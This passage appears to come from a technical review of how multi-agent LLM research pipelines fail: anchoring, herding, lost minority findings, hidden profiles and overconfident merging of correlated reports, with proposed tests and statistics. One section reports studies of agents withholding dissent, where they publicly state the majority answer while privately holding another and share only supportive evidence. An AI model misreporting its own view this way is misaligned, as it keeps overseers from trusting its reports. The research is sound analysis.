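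Audits of real research runs show a pattern consistent with anchoring. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on DeepHalluBench. This benchmark contains 100 tasks selected or altered to provoke errors. The researchers grouped the text that each agent had retrieved by meaning and ranked the groups by relevance. They then gave each group that the agent had ignored a penalty:

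penalty = size of the group × number of less relevant groups the agent used ÷ relevance rank

An agent scores worst when it skips a large, highly relevant group of text and uses many poorer ones. In later stages of the runs, agents used far less of what they retrieved, and this neglect tended to increase even when search results became more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect". They also found that agents ignored small groups more often than large ones of similar relevance (84% versus 74%), so a finding that appears early and is repeated on many pages may be favored for both reasons.

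Nobody changed the order of the evidence in these runs, so other explanations remain. A late page may be relevant but repeat what the agent already knows, so ignoring it does no harm. Zhan and colleagues also report that in Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. But early errors have more steps left to affect, so some imbalance would appear even without anchoring. The snooker run described earlier, in which the agent settled on a match too soon, is a clearer individual case of anchoring.

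### Drafts and abandoned searches

A draft written before the last report arrives can also become an anchor. The integrating agent may only adjust the draft's wording to fit a late finding that should have changed the conclusion.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern in agents that answer questions about data. GPT-5.5 often answered without using a tool. When the experimenters forced it to act first, it ran one action and then repeated its original answer. Forcing a single agent to act, or to make as many calls as a multi-agent system, closed at most 37% of the accuracy gap between the two.

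An integrating agent asked to check its draft against late reports could return the draft unchanged. Waiting for all the reports before writing is safer, but a slow subagent may delay everything, so a deadline is still necessary. If a report arrives after the answer is written, the developer can have a fresh copy of the agent write a new answer from the complete set without seeing the old one, though this requires another merge.

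*ODSA* (2026) goes further, describing a design in which the orchestrator never attempts the problem itself and so has no solution of its own to anchor on. Most of the workers see only the problem and their own task. The orchestrator still reads their solutions in sequence, so it could anchor on the early ones, and the design has not been tested as a remedy for anchoring.

Records of unsuccessful work can also keep an agent from changing its approach. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten search steps along a dead end and compared them with agents that had an equally long history of irrelevant searches. The dead-end history made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search, by 4 to 17 points in seven of them and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next. Attributing the same work to another assistant made no detected difference, so a fresh subagent may not help if it receives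 its predecessor's notes.

Some pipelines pass on such notes by design. The subagent prompt in *AOrchestra* (2026) includes context from previous attempts to indicate what the next subagent should repeat or avoid. The histories in Xiao and Yu's experiment did not mark the path as a failure, so a note that a line of search failed, and why, might work better than a bare transcript.

### Earlier answers shown to later agents

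When agents answer in sequence and see one another's answers, one early choice can influence all the rest. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

For each model, one population of 1,440 agents worked without seeing anyone else's choices. Eight populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. Another eight saw the same counts with the most recommended songs at the top. Every population started with all counts at zero, so any early lead came from its own first members.

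To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in these populations with its share among the independent agents:

divergence = sum over all songs of: share with counts × log(share with counts ÷ independent share)

The divergence is zero if the counts have no effect. The researchers applied the same measure to a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people when the songs were in random order and about four times as far when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the independent agents' preferences did, and this held for all 13 models.

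People's choices also tended to recover. In 15 of 16 human populations, the second half of the choices matched independent preferences better than the first half. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to choose four. Song preferences also have no correct answer, unlike most research questions. More capable models generally diverged less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much more reliable, because the songs and the model stayed the same.

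The order in which agents respond can also affect a small group's verdict. *Position* (2026) put the same 5,760 applications to four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, in all 24 sequences. With a small Llama model, approval rates ranged from 36.4% to 97.8% depending on the sequence. One remedy is to have each agent submit its finding before it sees any others, as parallel subagents already do in their first round. The risk returns when the lead agent includes a summary of that round in the next round's assignments.

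### Evidence that order matters little

Other studies have found small order effects or none. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarize 500 and then 1,000 public comments on each of two topics. It found no consistent rise or fall, from the beginning of the list to the end, in how well the summaries represented the comments.

Any order effect may also favor the last report. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, gave one model the answers of five others, arranged by accuracy. Placing the most accurate answers last produced results 0 to 3 points better than placing them first. An instruction to "pay special attention to later reports" could therefore worsen this bias.

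Much of the disagreement disappears if anchoring depends on what the agent does between findings. The models in both studies received all their material at once and didn't have to choose which pages to read or when to stop searching. Xiao and Yu found little effect on wrong answers under similar conditions. Summarizing opinions also differs from choosing between them, because a summary can cover early and late comments equally well and still draw its main conclusion from the early ones.

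Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Reversing the order of the reports could turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right without changing accuracy. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model had to choose the best of eight candidate database queries. When it saw the candidates in two different orders, it made the same choice only 19% of the time, compared with 12.6% by chance. Some candidates may have been equally good, so a different choice did not necessarily mean a different answer.

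### Shuffling and repeated merges

Shuffling the reports once makes the favored report random, so no subagent has a lasting advantage across many questions, but each answer may still be anchored on whichever report the shuffle favored. Combining several merges is better. In the database task, making choices within reshuffled groups and adding a tie-break raised agreement from 19% to 33%, but most choices still depended on order or chance.

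Chance matters because a model can change its answer even when its input stays the same. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, had small models choose between conflicting solutions to competition mathematics problems. Reversing the order of the solutions changed 48.3% of the wrong choices and 14.0% of the correct ones. Asking again in the same order changed 44.2% and 11.7%, so the reversal added only about 4 and 2 percentage points.

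Repeated merges are still useful for finding doubtful conclusions. When the models disagreed, 30.3% of their initial choices were correct, compared with 42.4% of the choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed and 40.6% of those that stayed the same on a plain repeat. An integrating agent could therefore merge the reports twice, in opposite orders, and request another search where the conclusions differ. Agreement between the merges is weaker evidence, since both can make the same mistake.

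### An order-swap test

A developer can test an integrating agent on saved reports without rerunning searches. The test needs about 100 questions with known answers, each with one report supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and several that are inconclusive. The developer should remove subagents' names and phrases such as "as noted above" from the reports but leave the dates in.

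The agent merges each set twice, once with the wrong report first and once with the right report in its place. The tester then counts how often each order produces the wrong answer:

order effect = wrong answers with the wrong report first − wrong answers with the right report first

Suppose the integrating agent answers 45 of 100 questions wrong when the wrong report comes first and 30 wrong when the right one does. The order effect is 15 percentage points. If 20 questions were answered wrong only when the wrong report came first and 5 only when the right one did, the margin of error is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random changes should occur equally often in both directions and cancel out on average. A tester who instead counts every changed answer needs to merge each set of reports again in the same order and subtract the changes that occur anyway.

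Further versions of the test can locate the cause:

| What the tester changes | What a changed conclusion suggests |
|---|---|
| The order of reports in a single input | Position bias or anchoring |
| The order of reports that arrive one at a time, with a chance to search between them | Anchoring on the first finding, if the effect is larger than with a single input |
| Whether the agent writes a draft before the last report | Anchoring on the draft |
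| The answer that the plan expects | Anchoring on the expectation |
| The name attached to each report | Deference to a source |

Some question sets should contain much better evidence for one side, because an agent that uses order only to break ties is less worrying than one that lets an undated directory outweigh a recent filing because the directory came first. The tester should also replace a decisive report with one that supports the opposite answer and check that the conclusion changes. Otherwise an agent that always answers "unclear" would get a perfect score.

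## Lost dissent and when a minority is right

An integrating agent that avoids anchoring can still go wrong if it settles disagreements by counting reports. Suppose four subagents report that a woman is a director of a company, each citing a business directory, while a fifth cites a filing that records her resignation. If the integrating agent checks the dates and finds that the company reappointed her after the filing, it has good grounds for rejecting the fifth report. If it rejects the report only because it is outnumbered, this counts as lost dissent even if she is still a director.

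The term therefore describes how a pipeline treats a minority finding, whether or not the finding is true. There are four ways to lose one before anyone has examined its evidence:

- The subagent never voices it. It reads the contrary page but leaves it out of its report.
- A summary drops it. The finding is in the report but not in the shorter text that the next agent reads.
- A vote defeats it. The integrating agent reads the finding, then decides by the number of reports on each side.
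- The final text records it without effect. The conclusion is as firm as it would have been otherwise, as happened with the Energy Department's dissent on the aluminum tubes.

As with losses at the handoff, each form needs its own repair.

A stated reason for rejecting a finding doesn't prove that the integrating agent examined the evidence, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice it made by counting how many agents agreed. A better sign is that different evidence would have changed the decision.

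### Suppressed minorities in medical systems

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, counted such losses in systems where agents with specialist roles discuss a medical question and settle on an answer. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covers 14,400 cases across six architectures, six question sets (three text-only and three with medical images) and four models for each type of question. A separate language model followed each run without altering it and checked for ten kinds of failure.

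An incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of cases. This is a share of all the audited cases, including those in which no correct minority existed, so the risk to a correct minority is higher than 5.11%. Authority bias, which means accepting a view because of the speaker's role without checking the case, appeared in 28.76%. Both failures were more common when a system had to combine its agents' views a second or third time:

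| Synthesis round | Syntheses audited | Correct minority suppressed | Authority bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,802 | 3.75% | 35.30% |
| Second | 310 | 17.42% | 63.23% |
| Third | 96 | 18.75% | 68.75% |

(The overall rate of authority bias is lower than any in the table because it also covers separate decision steps, where the bias was less common.)

Zhu and colleagues conclude that authority bias strengthens from round to round. But few cases reached the later rounds, and those were probably the ones the agents found hardest, so authority bias might have been common in them from the start. Authority bias appeared in 10.6% of cases with HealthcareAgent, which integrates the views only once, as a basic research pipeline does, and in 49.44% with MedAgents, which can repeat the synthesis.

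Two of the audited cases went wrong in opposite directions. In one, the radiology agent saw enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, while two other agents read them as normal. The integrating agent noted that radiology was the relevant expertise but still sided with the other two. In the other case, two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, and the integrating agent overruled them because the agent labeled "Radiology" disagreed. Always deferring to the radiology agent would have corrected the first answer, but the audit counts that deference as a failure in the second. In both cases, someone needed to look at the scan again.

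Agents can also reach the same answer for conflicting reasons, and counting votes can't reveal that disagreement. In one case, three specialists chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the integrating agent called the difference a matter of terminology.

The rates are approximate because the auditing model made errors. Medical experts rejected 48 of 200 failures that it had flagged and found 6 failures among 200 checks that it had passed. The measure of suppressed minorities also counts only cases where a correct minority first appeared, so a system whose agents all made the same mistake would score perfectly on it.

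### The argument for keeping minority findings

The argument has four premises:

1. Agents working on the same question often disagree.
2. When they disagree, the minority is sometimes right.
3. Once a pipeline has dropped a finding, the reader can't recover it.
4. Someone who examines the evidence can tell right minorities from wrong ones better than a count can.

The first three are enough to justify keeping a minority finding. Overruling the majority also requires the fourth.

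He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) report figures for the first two in *Minority Sentinel*. Three models from different developers (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions on science, mathematics and common sense, first alone and then after two rounds of debate. They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Always choosing the correct side of a split would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, from 74.3% to 84.3%. No rule for settling splits could have corrected the errors on the remaining 15.7% of questions.

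The third premise is nearly true by definition, since not even the lead agent will search again for a finding unless it has detected that the finding is missing.

The same figures are a strong argument against siding with the minority by default. Doing so every time would have gained 175 right answers and lost 511, lowering accuracy by 19 points. In the odds formula given earlier, a two-to-one majority started with odds of about 3 to 1 in its favor. Overturning it required evidence at least three times as likely if the minority was right as if the majority was.

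The threshold depends on the kind of question. The minority was right in 47% of the splits on one test of common sense, where a little evidence would have been enough to side with it, but in only 14% on a test of what pronouns refer to. A developer can't assume the 25.5% figure applies to their own pipeline, because it comes from small, older models that had seen one another's answers. Subagents with separate assignments will also disagree less often, because few of them answer the same question.

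### Attempts to recover correct minorities

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. He and colleagues tested it with Minority Sentinel, a small program that reads the record of a debate and decides whether to overturn the vote. It applies decision trees to 22 features, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. They compared it with GPT-4o, which read the same debates and judged them directly.

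| Method | Right answers recovered | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Perfect choice | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

GPT-4o recovered more right answers than Minority Sentinel but overturned the vote too readily. Minority Sentinel succeeded by intervening in only 48 of the 686 split votes.

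Its gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat overstated. He and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test using the same predictions they used to measure the gain, and the best single threshold for all tests gave 1.08 points. The most useful features also came from the debate itself, such as how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning, and parallel subagents that never talk to one another produce no such record.

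He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots that language models share. However, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from changing what a language model compares. Their system, AgentAuditor, arranges the agents' reasoning in a tree that branches wherever the agents diverge. At each branch, an auditing model reads the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side with better support. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples where the popular side was not reliably right.

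On a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor recovered 65% of the correct minorities and kept 97% of the correct majorities. An ordinary judge recovered 7% and kept 90%. At those rates, AgentAuditor improves accuracy if there is at least one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities, while the judge would need about three for every two. (The judge did much better on competition problems, where it recovered 73% of the correct minorities.)

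AgentAuditor beat majority voting by an average of about 3.2 points across four benchmarks. The tests used small models, and the gain on the school problems shrank from 3.3–4.1 points with the weakest model to 0.4–0.7 with the strongest. The method also can't help if no agent has the right answer.

*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) used stronger models. Four agents using the same model approached each question differently, for example by planning or by answering a critic, and a synthesis agent chose among their answers after reading their reasoning. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level problems. When a wrong answer had more votes than the right one, the synthesis agent still chose the right one in 22% of cases with DeepSeek V3.2 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

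Kankariya and Arık report this as a net gain of 2.1 to 2.4 points. But their figures equal the number of recovered answers divided by the total number of questions, with nothing subtracted for correct majorities that the synthesis agent overruled. By that measure, GPT-4o's rulings in the Minority Sentinel experiment would count as a gain of 4 points, although they made the results worse.

With Gemini 3 Flash, at least one of the four agents had the right answer to 20.7% of the questions on which they all disagreed. The synthesis agent chose correctly on only 5.8% of those questions, about as often as a random pick would. When all four agreed, the final answer was still wrong nearly half the time.

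The fourth premise therefore holds, but the measured gains are small, and a method that overturns votes too readily does harm. AgentAuditor's approach transfers most easily to research. An integrating agent can find the exact claim two reports disagree on and compare the sources for it, instead of judging which report is more convincing as a whole.

### Facts that only one agent holds

All these methods work only if an agent has reached the right answer. In a hidden profile, no agent has, because the facts that everyone shares point to a wrong option and the facts that would reveal the right one are scattered among the group. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985 to study why groups of people neglect what only one member knows.

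*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose a safe place to go. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the blocked trails. No single agent has grounds to dissent, so a rule that protects minority conclusions would not help here.

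Li and colleagues assembled 65 such tasks into a benchmark called HiddenBench and tested 15 models. Groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The gap doesn't show how often research agents fail this way, because the researchers kept only those generated tasks that GPT-4.1 usually failed without the private facts and solved with them.

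The experiments show that the groups failed at sharing facts. On 18 of the tasks, forcing every agent to disclose all its facts at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Asking agents to share everything was less effective, bringing GPT-4.1 to 46.7% on three tasks. Telling one agent in four to play devil's advocate roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on those three tasks but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A more dependable remedy was to have each agent share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds, before anyone voted. With this method, three models reached 73 to 80% accuracy.

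A newer model has the same problem. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated a private fact in full in only 1.7% of cases, though the count misses paraphrases. A model that read the whole discussion then decided correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% when it had no notes and 90% when it had every fact.

Parallel subagents don't hold discussions, but a subagent that has read dozens of pages can't practically report everything in them, so it too can leave out a fact that only it has found.

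### Rare facts and relevant facts

One rule is to keep whatever the fewest agents have said, since the others will repeat the rest. Another is to keep whatever is relevant to the decision. Imel and colleagues tested both rules with CrossProfile, a benchmark of 60 decisions with 12 facts each. Five facts support the right option, three are true but favor a rival, and four are irrelevant. The wording of the facts stays the same throughout, but who knows them varies. For each group of facts, either all four agents know it or it is divided among them so that only one agent knows each fact. A model then decides from notes too short to hold everything.

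Keeping the rarest facts led to correct decisions 90 to 97% of the time in the classic hidden profile. When the supporting facts were common and the misleading ones rare, accuracy fell to between 18 and 40%. Averaged over all the arrangements, this rule did no better than choosing facts at random. Keeping relevant facts did better on average, with accuracy of 73 to 75%, but in the classic hidden profile it scored 20 to 32 points below keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts are relevant too.

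The balance of the facts that survived mattered most. The two smaller models were right in 10 to 14% of decisions when the notes favored a wrong option by two facts, and in 96% when the notes favored the right option by four or more. An integrating agent that condenses reports should therefore keep the strongest evidence on each side of a disagreement, regardless of how many subagents found it.

The notes also listed which agents had stated each fact, and the models gave extra weight to facts with more names. In the classic hidden profile, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, even when the notes contained every fact. The extra weight was a mistake because the experimenters had given the same fact to all four agents. The extra weight helped when the common facts were the useful ones, and removing the names then lowered one model's accuracy by about 11 points. "Four subagents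 found this" is therefore informative only if they found it separately, a condition the next section examines.

### When agents withhold their dissent

An agent may also reach the right conclusion and not say so. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of several others. When most of those contradict its private answer, it states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.

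Suppose that nearly every agent is wrong. An agent with the right answer then always faces a wrong majority. It withholds its answer and goes on to abandon it with probability c × a. With probability 1 − c it speaks up, and the visible disagreement leads agents, including the speaker, to reconsider. If reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than not, this adds on balance γ new correct agents for each one who speaks, where γ is the net correction rate. In each round, the number of correct agents is therefore multiplied by:

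growth = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows only if this exceeds 1, which requires the withholding rate to be below a critical value:

c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold c* is about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the correct minority grows by 27% in the first round. If they withhold 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17%, and further discussion only strengthens the wrong consensus.

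Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by asking each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, a private one. They don't claim that the private answer is what the model believes. On their own hidden-profile task, discussion improved accuracy less the further c rose above c*. The pattern also appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark but was unclear on a fourth test. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it.

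In a follow-up with four models, making agents always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Preventing them from doing so increased the gain for only one model, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

Reasoning models withheld less information but adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. Turning their reasoning off made discussion more useful.

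As with herding, a parallel first round avoids this kind of withholding, because the subagents see no majority to follow. But even without a majority, a subagent may share selectively by settling on a conclusion and citing only the pages that support it.

### Separate rules for keeping and acting

Keeping a dissent and acting on it have different consequences, so they need different rules. Keeping one adds a sentence or two to the report, while dropping it can't be undone. The standard for keeping a dissent can therefore be low. It should cite a source that someone can check, and it should change the conclusion if true, regardless of how many subagents reported it. Some standard is still necessary, because keeping every dissent would be like putting a caveat on every line.

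The majority is right in most splits, so overruling it requires stronger evidence than siding with it. The integrating agent should overrule it only after comparing the evidence on the disputed point, and only if that evidence outweighs the majority's initial advantage. That advantage may be close to zero when two subagents agree because they repeat the same page.

Between keeping a finding and adopting it, the integrating agent can order another search. Suppose that a wrong answer costs as much as 20 searches and that the minority has a 25% chance of being right. One more search is then worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-five chance of revealing a correct minority, since 0.25 × 0.2 × 20 = 1. This is also a safeguard against recording a dissent without effect. If the integrating agent writes down which document would settle the disagreement, someone can go and look for it. (The section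 on designs describes registers for such entries.)

### A planted-minority test

A developer can test an integrating agent on about 100 questions with known answers, using five saved reports for each. Every question needs strong evidence for the right answer, such as a recent filing, and weak evidence for a wrong one, such as an undated directory. As in CrossProfile, the wording of the evidence stays the same and only the number of reports citing it changes:

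| Version | One report cites | Four reports cite | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right minority | The filing | The directory | Adopt the minority finding |
| Wrong minority | The directory | The filing | Keep the majority finding |

All four reports in the majority should cite the same document, because four separate directories might reasonably outweigh one filing. The two results then combine into a single figure:

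net gain per 100 splits = right minorities × share adopted − wrong minorities × share adopted

Suppose the minority is right in 25 of 100 splits. An integrating agent that adopts the minority's answer in 60% of the splits where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong gains 15 correct answers and loses 7.5. If the agent instead adopts 25% of the wrong minority answers, it still gains 15 but loses almost 19, so it does more harm than good.

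A third version checks whether the evidence affects the integrating agent's answer. The tester takes the set in which the minority is right and replaces the filing with a second undated directory, leaving the minority's conclusion unchanged. If the integrating agent gives the same answer with the same probability, it did not weigh the filing, whatever reasons it wrote down. The tester should also check whether the final text mentions the minority finding, to distinguish a finding that was dropped from one that was recorded but did not affect the answer.

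Saved reports can't show findings that subagents leave out. To detect these omissions, the developer has to put the filing among the pages that one subagent reads, along with several directories that contradict it, and check whether the subagent's report mentions the filing.

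## Overconfident fusion of reports that are not independent

Overconfident fusion means merging reports into a conclusion with more certainty than the reports together support. It usually starts when several reports agree. If five subagents all report that a woman sits on a company's board, the integrating agent may treat the claim as nearly certain, reasoning that five agents are unlikely to make the same mistake.

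This reasoning is sound when the reports are independent. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and each subagent answers such questions correctly 70% of the time. Each report in favor then multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and five of them bring the odds to 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. The Marquis de Condorcet published a related theorem about juries in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 100% as the jury grows.

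The calculation depends on three premises:

- Each subagent is more likely to report the claim if it is true than if it is false.
- The subagents' errors are independent given the truth, so one subagent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
- Whatever the subagents believed in common before they searched counts only once.

The first premise can hold on average and still fail for a particular question. Subagents that are right 70% of the time overall may nearly always be wrong about a director who resigned last month, because outdated pages outnumber the new filing. Adding subagents then makes the wrong answer look more certain. Failures of the other two premises are easier to quantify.

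### Three reports of 75%

Suppose the lead agent concludes from its background research that a claim is 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It includes this research in the assignments it gives to three subagents. Each subagent then finds some evidence of its own and reports a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

By the odds formula given earlier, a subagent's reported odds equal the prior odds times a factor that its own evidence contributes. Dividing the reported odds by the prior odds recovers that factor, here 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, someone who saw all of them would start from the prior odds and multiply by every factor in turn:

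pooled odds = prior odds × (odds 1 ÷ prior odds) × … × (odds n ÷ prior odds)

The prior odds appear once as a multiplier and n times as a divisor, so the expression simplifies to:

pooled odds = (odds 1 × odds 2 × … × odds n) ÷ (prior odds)^(n − 1)

In *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, Bordley (1982) derived this kind of rule from axioms. The same formula gave exact answers in Chu and Shen's test with three instruments. For the three reports of 75%, it gives odds of 27 ÷ 2.25, or 12 to 1. An integrating agent that simply multiplied the reported odds would get 27 to 1, because it would count the lead agent's background research three times.

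| What the integrating agent assumes | Pooled odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence, shared background ignored | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 96.4% |
| Separate evidence, shared background counted once | 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 92.3% |
| Two documents, one of them read by two subagents | 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6 | 85.7% |
| One document read by all three | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 75.0% |

If all three subagents read one document, the claim has a 25% chance of being false. The figure of 96.4% implies a chance of 3.6%, which is seven times too low. (Three readings do protect against misreading, so the right answer could be a little above 75% if part of each subagent's doubt concerned its own reading. They can't make the document itself more reliable.)

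The rule also assumes that each report is well calibrated. Suppose that claims the subagents rate at 75% are true only 65% of the time. Each report should then multiply the odds by 1.24 instead of 2, and the three together justify 74% instead of 92.3%. The error grows from 10 percentage points in each report to 18 in the merged answer. Developers shouldn't assume good calibration. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and named predictability, which includes calibration, as one of two areas that most urgently need research.

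Another objection is that the rule's form leaves a decision maker no way to express beliefs about how an expert's assessment depends on the decision maker's own. Clemen (1986) made this criticism of a similar multiplicative rule in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities*. Calibrating the expert properly requires working out that dependence, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Likewise, an integrating agent can apply the formula easily, but most of the work is deciding whether the formula's conditions hold.

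### When averaging is too timid

To be cautious, an integrating agent could average the probabilities. In the example, the average is 75%, which is right if the subagents all read the same document but much too low if they read three different ones.

The loss can be larger when a claim starts out unlikely. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being up for sale, and three subagents each find a different sign of it: a bank's engagement letter, a hiring freeze and a set of newly audited accounts. Each sign alone raises the probability to 30%. All three subagents would call a sale unlikely, so a vote would reject it unanimously, and averaging would give 30%. If the signs are independent given the truth, the pooling rule gives 86%. Multiplying the reported odds without accounting for the shared prior gives 7%, which would also lead to the wrong conclusion.

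An average can never fall outside the range of the reports, so it can't reflect evidence that accumulates. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, built a statistical model of forecasts around differences in what the forecasters know. An integrating agent needs the same information, because three reports of 75% look alike whether they rest on one document or three. (Neither averaging nor pooling can recover facts that the probabilities leave out, as in the example of the two connectors.)

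### What ten reports are worth

Most real cases lie between a single shared document and fully separate evidence. A formula for the effective number of sources covers these cases.

Suppose n subagents each estimate how many people a flood displaced. Their errors have the same variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The average of the n estimates has this variance:

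variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as precise:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent reports. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this equivalence for experts with normally distributed errors. Survey statisticians know the formula from Leslie Kish, who used it for samples of similar people.

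| Correlation | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many subagents the system runs, their reports are equivalent to at most 1 ÷ r independent reports, where r is the correlation between their errors. When r is 0.5, a hundred reports provide barely more information than ten do. Reducing r to 0.1 would make those ten reports about three times as informative.

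If the errors are normally distributed and all the reports agree, together they multiply the odds by one report's factor raised to the power of the effective number of reports. Ten independent reports that each double the odds would take a claim from even odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.8, and the odds rise only to 2^1.8, or about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%.

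### Merging when the correlation is unknown

An integrating agent rarely knows r. Engineers have the same difficulty when robots share position estimates, since the robots may have used the same map or already exchanged data. The textbook *State Estimation* (2026) describes the simplest failure, in which a robot merges an estimate with a copy of that estimate as though the two were independent. This halves the stated variance even though the robot has learned nothing.

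The error grows if two robots keep exchanging estimates. Suppose each starts with an independent measurement of variance 1, and they take turns sending their current estimates. If the receiver treats each message as new information, the stated variance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and then 1/8 over four messages, although the two original measurements only justify a variance of 1/2.

Covariance intersection is a standard way to merge estimates without knowing their correlation. For a single number, it uses this formula:

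1 ÷ merged variance = w ÷ variance A + (1 − w) ÷ variance B

Covariance intersection merges estimates A and B using a weight w between 0 and 1, which sets how far the result leans toward each. The formula for independent estimates gives both full weight. For two estimates of variance 1, an example in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), covariance intersection gives a merged variance of 1 for any w, while the independence formula gives 0.5. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU)* (2010) explains that covariance intersection stays valid for every possible correlation because its merged variance is large enough for the worst one.

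Covariance intersection avoids overconfidence but loses precision when the reports are independent. For a single number, it achieves its lowest variance by giving all the weight to the most precise report, so nine further reports that are no more precise add nothing, even if they are independent. It does better when the estimates are precise about different quantities. Suppose one robot knows its east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 4, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, compared with 0.8 if the estimates were independent. This is lower than each robot's variance in its weaker direction but higher than in its stronger one.

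For probabilities, the nearest counterpart is a weighted average of the reports' log odds, with weights that add up to 1. Three reports of 75% give a combined estimate of 75%. The method protects only against unknown correlation, so an integrating agent that merges overconfident reports this way will still be overconfident.

Engineers also try to prevent the problem by changing what robots share. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange the information each new measurement added, where possible, rather than their complete estimates, because these additions are closer to independent. A subagent could likewise report where its own evidence came from and how strongly it favors a claim, leaving out the lead agent's expectation.

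### How often models make the same mistake

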